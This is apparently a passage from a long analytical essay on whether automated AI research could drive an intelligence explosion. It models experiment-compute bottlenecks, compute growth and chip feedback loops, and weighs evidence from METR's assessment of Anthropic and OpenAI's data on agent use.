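Chan and colleagues also make research effort proportional to software efficiency, in a calculation that they say ignores compute. Using averages of the estimates Ho and Whitfill made from counts of papers, they find that each doubling of efficiency would take 24% less time than the one before, and that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With the same values but fixed experiment compute and a share of 0.67, each doubling would take 46% more time than the one before.

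### Whether better AI researchers could save experiment compute

These discounts would be too large if AI researchers learned more from each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this directly in *TasteVal*. They gave AI systems and human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, with up to 40 hours on one chip for each attempt. The AI or human being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI programmer wrote and ran the code for everyone, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the comparison.

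The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human attempt with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In a Cobb-Douglas function with a compute share of 0.67, this is equivalent to having 2.3 times as much experiment compute, which would raise research effort by about 75%. A single gain of this size would not remove the discount for fixed hardware. Even if the savings kept growing as fast as AI labour, the efficiency return would recover only to 0.80.

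Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute saving of the leading systems had doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency implies a doubling about every nine months. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%.

This trend is weak evidence about fixed hardware, because developers were also using more compute to train the systems. It also depends on the measure, since the systems' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and a single chip is far too small for a near-frontier experiment. The systems also saved time on the same chip, which may not carry over to a company that has to divide its chips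 among millions of AI researchers working at once.

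## Frozen hardware compared with growing compute

The discounts for scarce experiments mostly depend on the assumption that AI companies stop adding chips on the day AI takes over their research. No leading company plans to do that. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. If compute keeps growing, the same equations give a very different forecast.

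### Why modelers freeze hardware

Modelers freeze hardware to isolate the effect of software. When chips and software improve together, it is hard to tell which one is speeding up progress.

Freezing hardware is also a fair approximation over short periods, because new chips take time to make. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning one takes much less. Chipmakers can start printing a new design within weeks, but they would need roughly a year to print as many chips as the world already has. A new chip factory takes years to build. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows only about 26% in three months.

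Ord notes that two early modelers, the computer scientists Solomonoff and Hans Moravec, instead wrote equations in which AI labour sped up Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips.

A model with frozen hardware leaves out the growth in compute that would happen anyway, which would allow more experiments and more AI researchers to run. It also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up this growth by designing better chips or earning the money to buy more of them.

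### The long-run rate with growing compute

Suppose AI does all the research, and experiment compute and labour combine in a Cobb-Douglas function. Compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers both grow at a rate g. AI labour also grows with software efficiency, so its growth rate is g + g_A. Research effort then grows at

g_F = α·g + (1 − α)·(g + g_A) = g + (1 − α)·g_A

Software improves at a steady rate only when g_A = r·g_F, where r is λ/β. Substituting the first equation into this one and solving for g_A gives

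g_A = r·g ÷ [1 − (1 − α)·r]

Software growth settles at a steady rate if (1 − α)·r, the deflated r, is below 1. If it is above 1, software growth keeps accelerating even on fixed chips. If it is below 1 and compute is frozen, compute's growth rate g is 0, and so is the long-run growth rate of software. Software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI show how much this matters. Their r of 0.955 and compute share of 0.67 put deflated r at only 0.32. But if OpenAI's compute kept growing after automation at its recent logarithmic rate of 1.3 a year, or 3.7-fold, software would in the long run grow at

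0.955 × 1.3 ÷ (1 − 0.33 × 0.955) = 1.8

That is sixfold a year, compared with the rate of 1.1 (threefold a year) that Ho and Whitfill use for recent progress. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead (g = 0.92), the long-run rate would be 1.3 (3.6-fold a year). Ho and Whitfill did not publish this calculation, but it follows from their numbers.

The same assumptions therefore rule out a software-only explosion but still predict faster progress than today's. The growth rate settles at a higher constant level because AI labour grows much faster than a human workforce can. OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year, whereas more chips and better software together would increase AI labour about 22-fold a year in the first example.

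If compute grew less than 2.2-fold a year, fully automated research would eventually improve software more slowly than OpenAI's human researchers do now.

The compute share affects the long-run rate here too. If the share is 0.4 and r is recalculated to fit the same history, the rate with g at 1.3 is 3.9 instead of 1.8. If compute accounts for all past progress, the rate is exactly 1.1, and automation makes no lasting difference.

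The outlook is also worse if compute and labour are complements. AI labour outgrows compute until experiments are the only limit, so research effort grows at the same rate as compute, g, and software grows at r·g. With Ho and Whitfill's r, r·g is 1.2 if compute grows 3.7-fold a year and 0.9 if it grows 2.5-fold, which is slower than today. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, growing compute may not help, because the largest training runs may grow as fast.

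The formula also assumes that any number of researchers can usefully work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions this assumption. If the workforce grew 22-fold a year, it would soon become clear whether the assumption holds.

### The temporary jump at automation

The long-run rate says little about the first months after automation, when a company suddenly gains a huge AI workforce. Under Davidson and Houlden's definition of full automation, with their median λ of 0.6 and a compute share of 0.67, software progress becomes about six times as fast at first. Using Ho and Whitfill's r, the growth equation then gives these speeds, as multiples of today's:

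| Time since automation | Compute frozen | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Compute grows 3.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 year | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

In all three columns, most of the jump disappears within a year because ideas get harder to find. Compute growth makes little difference over the first three months, when software becomes 3.5 times as efficient with frozen compute and 3.8 times as efficient with the fastest growth. Over a decade, it makes a very large difference. With frozen compute, progress becomes slower than today's after about 21 months, which never happens in the other two cases.

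A larger initial workforce would raise the values in the top row without changing the long-run rate in each column, which depends only on r, α and g. The value of λ affects how quickly the jump fades. These figures ignore any limit on how efficient software can become, which would eventually slow progress in every column.

Fixed-hardware simulations are most useful for the first few months. If a fixed-hardware model with a low r were used to forecast a decade, it would imply that automating AI research eventually makes that research slower, mostly because the model assumes that no one buys more chips.

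### How fast compute is growing

The right value of g depends on whose compute it describes. Epoch AI has published several estimates:

| Measure | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power | 2023–2025 | About 4-fold |
| World stock of AI compute | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| World stock of AI compute | 2025 | About 3-fold |
| New capacity sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
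| Compute capacity | One year, published November 2026 | 2.6-fold |
| Capacity for running AI agents | One year, published November 2026 | 4.6-fold |

The 3.3-fold figure, from Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, measures growth in all the chips in use, while the 2.5-fold figure measures growth in the chips added each quarter. Epoch AI finds that these additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown more slowly since. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

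OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world's total because it started as a small share of it. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, but Epoch AI estimates that it still used only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's.

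That convergence is why we use two values of g. A rate of 1.3 is close to what OpenAI has achieved, and 0.92 is what its growth might fall to once there is little compute left to take from others. Growth had not clearly slowed by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

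Limited funding could slow compute growth further. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies use most of the world's compute, continuing to quadruple compute each year would require investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

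If investment levelled off, compute would keep growing for years, but its growth would eventually slow to the rate at which chips become more cost-effective, which has been about 30% a year. With compute growing at that rate, Ho and Whitfill's numbers imply that long-run software progress would be a third of today's pace, even if every researcher were automated.

The calculation assumes that compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers grow equally fast, but the last two rows of the table suggest that they may not. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw calculation, grew nearly twice as much as compute. If experiment compute grew 2.6-fold a year and the capacity for AI researchers 4.6-fold, the long-run rate under Cobb-Douglas would be 1.6, compared with 1.3 if both grew 2.6-fold. Under strong complements,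 the additional AI researchers would add nothing. Many experiments also involve running agents, so some would benefit from the faster growth in the capacity to run them.

### When AI helps to make the chips

So far g has been set outside the model, but AI could also raise it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops: AI improves its own software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. They expect AI to take over the work in that order. Software comes first because software companies can generate their own training data and already have access to their own workflows. Chip design is more varied, its specialists pass on much of their knowledge in person, and testing an idea takes physical experiments. Building factories also requires advanced robots.

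The loops add up to three kinds of intelligence explosion:

| Kind of explosion | Loops it needs | Chance that progress accelerates | Further room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | About 50% | 13 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | About 75% | 6 more |
| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | About 90% | 5 more, or 14 using the sun's energy from space |

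Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, which would lower the overall chances. They equate three orders of magnitude with the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the room for progress from software alone would be about four such jumps.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the newer loops separately, giving chip design a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself and chip production an 80% chance. The argument for chip production is that if robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Scarce raw materials could weaken this loop, though better technology has usually made up for scarcity in the past.

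These loops answer part of the objection about experiments. A shortage of compute can stop the software loop, but better and more numerous chips relieve the shortage. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* similarly objects that a critique of the software explosion did not discuss chip design. If software alone is too weak to drive the explosion, growth will be slower because it has to wait for new chips to reach data centres, and possibly for new factories.

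### An explosion condition that includes chips

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software, chips and the wider economy together. In the model, AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips and the calculations each chip can do. AI performs some fraction of the tasks in software research (S), hardware research (H), all other research (T) and the production of goods and services (Y). Higher output pays for more chips.

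An earlier version, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) presented in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, gives the condition for explosive growth. With the letters adapted to match the rest of the notation here, and with labour and capital together earning all income, it is

f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_T·r_T ÷ w + f_Y > 1

Each f is the fraction of tasks AI does, each r is the returns to research in that field, and w is labour's share of income. When AI labour grows by 1%, each term gives the further percentage growth in AI labour that this causes through one part of the economy. If the terms add up to more than 1, each round of growth is larger than the last.

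For w they use 0.6. They put r at 5 for hardware, based on Moore's law, and 0.32 for other research. For software, they give 0.825 from Stockfish and about 1.3 from other programs. Rounding the software figure to 1 turns the condition into

f_S + 5·f_H + 0.5·f_T + f_Y > 1

If AI did the same fraction of tasks everywhere, the threshold would be 1 ÷ 7.5, or 13%. Davidson and colleagues report the same threshold in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the 2026 paper, and calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double the steady rate of economic growth. They also write that automating a hardware research task contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating a task in ordinary production, whereas the 2025 coefficients imply five times as much.

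Under this condition, software progress that is too weak to explode alone can still contribute to an explosion. With r at 0.825, automating all software research contributes 0.825, which is below the threshold of 1. Automating 5% of tasks in each of the other three areas adds about 0.33 and raises the total to 1.15. Davidson and colleagues simulate a case of this kind, with all software research and 5% of other work automated, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They warn that reaching infinite growth could take many decades when the total is only just above 1.

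### Adding experiments to the condition

The software term includes only labour. Davidson and colleagues list compute bottlenecks, the time needed to build factories and the extra cost of expanding quickly among the things their 2025 version does not address. They think compute may be less of a problem than it seems, but their reason amounts to the disputed assumption that κ equals 1.

The 2026 paper examines the bottleneck that Jones and Tonetti describe, which comes from tasks that only people can do. It finds that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. But automating tasks doesn't supply experiments, so this result doesn't settle the dispute about compute.

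Experiment compute is easy to add to the condition. Let H stand for the sum of the three terms other than software. It measures how much the stock of compute grows when AI labour grows by 1%. If experiments have a share α in software research, and software research is fully automated, growth is explosive when

(1 − α)·r_S + H·(1 + α·r_S) > 1

A higher α weakens the loop from AI labour to software, but it strengthens the effect of new chips, which now supply experiments as well as AI researchers. Under strong complements, the condition becomes H·(1 + r_S) > 1. With the 2025 coefficients, these are the fractions of tasks AI would have to do in each of the other three areas:

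| Role of experiments in software research | r_S = 0.825 | r_S = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0% |
| Cobb-Douglas, compute share 0.67 | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Strong complements | 8.4% | 6.7% |

At the lower software return, 5% automation elsewhere is enough only if the model leaves out experiments. But the thresholds stay below 10% even when research inputs are strong complements, in which case a software explosion on fixed hardware is impossible unless ideas get easier to find. If only near-frontier experiments counted, and frontier runs grew as fast as compute, software would contribute nothing and the threshold would be about 15%.

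These percentages are low largely because the value for hardware is 5. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that this value describes a doubling of all inputs to hardware research, including laboratories and equipment, so thinking alone would achieve less. They also expect returns to fall as chips approach physical limits. With a value of 2.5, the 7.2% in the table becomes 12% and the 8.4% becomes 14%.

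The thresholds don't determine how long an explosion would take, and delays matter more for chips than for software. Ord treats the time needed to go round the feedback loop as the limit on runaway growth. That currently takes a few months for software, but it takes years if the loop includes building new factories. A model without construction time can reach a singularity in six years partly because its chips arrive as soon as they are paid for. Growth could still be faster than exponential with a fixed delay, so the missing construction time is a stronger objection to the six-year date than to acceleration itself.

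Better estimates would need data on several kinds of research at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves two of the necessary steps to future work. One is to separate research on software, hardware and data. The other is to estimate the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when economic growth funds more research.

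## Measured acceleration inside AI companies as a test

Until 2026, modelers had to estimate the effect of abundant AI labour from surveys, old spending data or other industries. AI now does enough of the work at leading companies that modelers can directly compare how much more productive researchers have become with how much faster AI is improving. If, for example, productivity has risen tenfold but the pace of progress has only doubled, something other than labour is probably holding research back, and experiment compute is a likely candidate.

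### How strong the feedback has to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, explains which quantities such a comparison needs. They draw AI research as a network of arrows between quantities. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength.

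In the main loop, better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better software. With the letters adapted, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips if

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the returns to research, u is the increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and c is the number of ECI points gained when software becomes 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). The ECI combines many benchmarks into one score.

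Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 and estimate c at 6.5, so u has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. A 1% gain in software efficiency adds 0.065 points, which at that threshold raises research effort by 1%, just enough to produce the next 1% gain.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate u from what Anthropic's own staff reported. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic engineers said in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. If AI made no difference to their productivity at the start of that period, u is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that u has been rising.

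Accounting for limits on experiment compute lowers the 9% further, because the condition concerns total research effort and the engineers were describing their own work. Under Cobb-Douglas with a compute share of one half, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, so u falls to about 4%. If compute and labour are complements, u also falls as AI labour becomes more abundant. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility but don't choose a formula for combining the inputs, because they think nobody understands well enough how AI and human researchers differ. They would rather measure u directly.

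In their full model, revenue from better AI also pays for more chips. They note that this is already happening at individual companies, so an acceleration at one company doesn't have to come from software alone.

Companies could fill most of the gaps in the data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software improves, how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on AI researchers. Anthropic has since made compute allocation one of three measures it shares in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

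### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate of the speed of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

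METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but says it would not be surprising if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the scores, and other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, which could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

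METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when progress first sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

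Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even METR and Anthropic researchers, who had access to the evidence, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

The test is also restricted to well-specified tasks, so a year of fast progress on them can't rule out a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to first speed up work whose results are easy to check, and they show how this could cause such a spurt. Suppose a company's computing costs come equally from two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the cost of that process to zero, total efficiency would only double, and progress would slow again.

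### How much more productive researchers have become

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much researchers' productivity would have had to increase to explain the doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. Researchers are only one input to software progress. In a Cobb-Douglas model that weights labour and experiment compute equally, their productivity has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Several months of faster progress have also used up some of the easier ideas, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times.

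Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds that this figure fits a Cobb-Douglas model surprisingly well. The fit would be evidence for the model if the figure were a measurement.

The other productivity figures are lower. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done.

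It is also unclear what people mean when they answer such questions. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt says that a fourfold gain strictly means the company would be equally happy without its AI tools if every employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful when its staff gave the fourfold figure. An engineer who finishes coding tasks four times as fast could honestly answer "four times" even if their overall gain were much smaller by this definition.

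METR has criticised such surveys for the same reason. In a report on its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the company's internal survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options coarse.

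### Solving for ρ

Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas production function, where ρ is 0, and calculates the productivity gain. If the reported productivity gain is correct, one can instead use the same figures to calculate ρ.

If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Suppose software used to account for half of progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume. If the other half is unchanged, the speed-up in software, s, satisfies

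0.5 + 0.5 × s = 1.8

so s is 2.6. Assume for now that software progress rises in proportion to research effort, which is reasonable if AI makes each researcher faster instead of adding more of them. Then F is 2.6. With experiment compute at the level it would have reached anyway, K is 1, and the CES function becomes

2.6^ρ = α + (1 − α) × 12^ρ

No simple formula gives ρ, but trial and error finds it quickly. With α at 0.5, the function gives a speed-up of 3.5 at ρ = 0, 3.0 at ρ = −0.2 and 2.6 at ρ = −0.4. The solution is ρ ≈ −0.39.

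That is almost exactly the value from American manufacturing that Erdil and Barnett used to argue against a software explosion. It would put the ceiling on research effort at about six times the level without AI, so unlimited AI labour could little more than double the present speed of software research on fixed compute. But small changes to the inputs give very different answers:

| What changes | ρ |
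|---|---|
| Nothing (α = 0.5, productivity × 12, progress × 2, 80% due to AI) | −0.39 |
| AI caused all of the acceleration | −0.19 |
| Progress × 1.5, the bottom of METR's 95% interval | −1.1 |
| Progress × 2.8, the top of the interval | 0.15 |
| Productivity × 6 | 0.15 |
| Compute share of 0.3 | −1.1 |
| Compute share of 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Experiment compute is twice what it would otherwise have been | −2.6 |
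| A year of faster progress has made ideas harder to find | 0.36 |

METR's estimate of the speed of progress is uncertain enough to be consistent with both sides of the dispute. If researchers are 12 times as productive, a ρ of −0.4 implies that AI has made overall progress 1.8 times as fast, and a ρ of 0 implies 2.2 times. No benchmark comparison is close to precise enough to distinguish the two. The formulas predict very different speeds only when labour is far more abundant than it was in 2026.

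The estimate of ρ is just as sensitive to the productivity figure. Halving that figure moves ρ from clearly negative to positive. If researchers are only four times as productive, no value of ρ satisfies the equation, because even if labour could perfectly replace compute, research would speed up 2.5 times rather than the required 2.6. At least one of the other inputs would then have to be wrong.

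The last row of the table applies Cotra's point about easier ideas. If software efficiency normally triples each year, a year of progress at 2.6 times the usual rate makes software about six times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. With the AI Futures Model's β of 0.315, research effort then has to be 4.5 times its usual level to maintain that pace. Cobb-Douglas with a 12-fold gain in productivity raises research effort to only 3.5 times its usual level, so ρ has to be positive. The correction would be smaller over a shorter period of fast progress.

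Delays could also produce a false sign of a bottleneck. The models that METR assessed came partly from research done months earlier, when AI was less helpful, while staff describe their productivity with the newest internal models. Comparing current productivity with the results of earlier research makes ρ look lower than it is. A lag of a few months would make a large difference at OpenAI, where agents worked fewer total hours than researchers before June 2026 and several times as many by August.

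Tasks that AI can't yet do have a similar effect. If people still had to choose projects and judge results at their old pace, research would speed up by less than the reported gain in productivity. In the equation, this shortfall would look like a limit on experiments, because compute is the only other input. Better AI might remove the delay from human work, but more chips would not.

Higher reported productivity would also affect the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. If the true gain had risen from four times to 12 times, u would have been above the 15% threshold over that stretch as long as the models gained fewer than about seven ECI points. With compute's share at one half, the limit would be about three and a half points.

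### Experiment compute at Anthropic

Experiment compute accounts for the largest change in the table, and Anthropic's public figures give the least information about it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% overstates AI's contribution for this reason. A company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they suddenly have far more ideas to test.

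Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, so Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct share of the acceleration is below one half.

Under the same formula, the required rise in productivity depends on whether research compute also grows. For software to improve 2.6 times as fast with no extra compute, researchers would have to become 5.7 times as productive. If research compute grows by the same factor as productivity, they need to become only 2.6 times as productive. If the company had made that smaller productivity gain but been unable to add chips, its research would have gone only about 1.7 times as fast.

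Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do and doesn't measure what it did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the faster progress, but Anthropic could still have shifted chips towards experiments. That shift would have to be large, because Anthropic's compute was already growing quickly before progress sped up, and growth at the same rate can't explain the speedup. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

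To give experiments more than their usual share of this growth, Anthropic would have had to take chips from training or customers, or find more at short notice. Each additional chip would probably have been harder to obtain than the last, so the assumption that compute for experiments grew proportionally as much as labour is an upper guess. Even a smaller increase would weaken the evidence for a high ρ, because compute would have caused some of the acceleration that the simple calculation attributes to labour.

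METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck for the coming year is also compatible with a low ceiling on how much research can speed up with fixed hardware. Takeoff models with that ceiling hold the number of chips constant, whereas Anthropic's compute has been growing fourfold a year. If that growth continues, the company won't reach the ceiling within a year, even if compute and research labor are complements.

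### Agents and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more detail on how researchers use AI but does not estimate how much faster AI is improving. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. For every workday of human labour, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 days.

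If a day of agent time were as useful as a day of human time, that would make research labour 4.1 times as large. Research effort would then double under Cobb-Douglas with a compute share of one half, or rise 1.8-fold at a ρ of −0.4. In practice, the two are not equally useful. Over the six months OpenAI examined, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

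In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose alongside the use of coding agents, as one would expect if writing code had been holding experiments back. But OpenAI points out that its compute also grew a lot over the same period. The count also doesn't measure the size of experiments, so we can't tell from it whether the increase came from more compute, smaller experiments or better use of chips.

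OpenAI expects compute to matter more as AI removes other obstacles, and calls it "another gating factor for progress". Agents have removed some of those obstacles. For example, they are good at fixing problems with internal research systems. Several teams saw attendance fall at their regular sessions for helping researchers with experiments, and one has ended its sessions to focus on other improvements.

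AI agents that help design experiments have also begun to use chips that could run those experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started below 1%, but it may no longer be small. Unless total research compute grew enough to make up for the increase, fewer chips were left for experiments.

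An interruption in August offers a better test than these trends. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number used for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

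Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, because they soon used the spare compute. This is consistent with compute being scarce at the company, but it doesn't show how valuable those experiments were. If tests on less advanced models taught researchers nearly as much, the restriction did little to slow research, and near-frontier experiments are less essential than Whitfill and Wu suspected. If researchers were only running low-value experiments to keep chips busy, the restriction could have slowed research considerably even though total compute use barely changed. OpenAI would need to compare the useful results from before and after the restriction to tell which happened.

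### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interprets the same evidence more optimistically. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he cites METR's estimate and OpenAI's figures as signs that AI is already speeding up its own development. He expects superintelligence by 2030, though he previously thought it would take most of a decade.

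Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems by working persistently and combining ideas from distant fields, without asking deep new questions. He thinks this style of work will be more valuable in AI research, because companies care much more about whether a method works than about whether anyone understands why.

A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, so an AI mathematician can discard thousands of failed attempts. But to find out whether a training method works, a company has to train a model with it. A large number of AI researchers searching through methods would use up experiment compute much faster than the same number of AI mathematicians. Patel's analogy is strongest for methods that researchers can test on small models, or for work such as making code run faster, where the test takes minutes.

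The history of the transformer provides some support for the idea that thinking can be a scarcer input than compute. Patel describes an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that the transformer could have been invented two years earlier, because several researchers had already recognised the usefulness of attention, its central mechanism. Barnett's estimate that the original experiments fitted on one machine with eight chips makes it more plausible that better researchers might have found the design sooner without much more compute. But this is only one case, selected because it succeeded, and it leaves out the failed alternatives that researchers would also have had to test.

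Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about the near future. They list limits on compute among the best arguments against acceleration, along with the possibility that AI will soon use up the improvements it can find by itself. But in a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill write that the evidence for these bottlenecks, including a shortage of experiments, is not overwhelming. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
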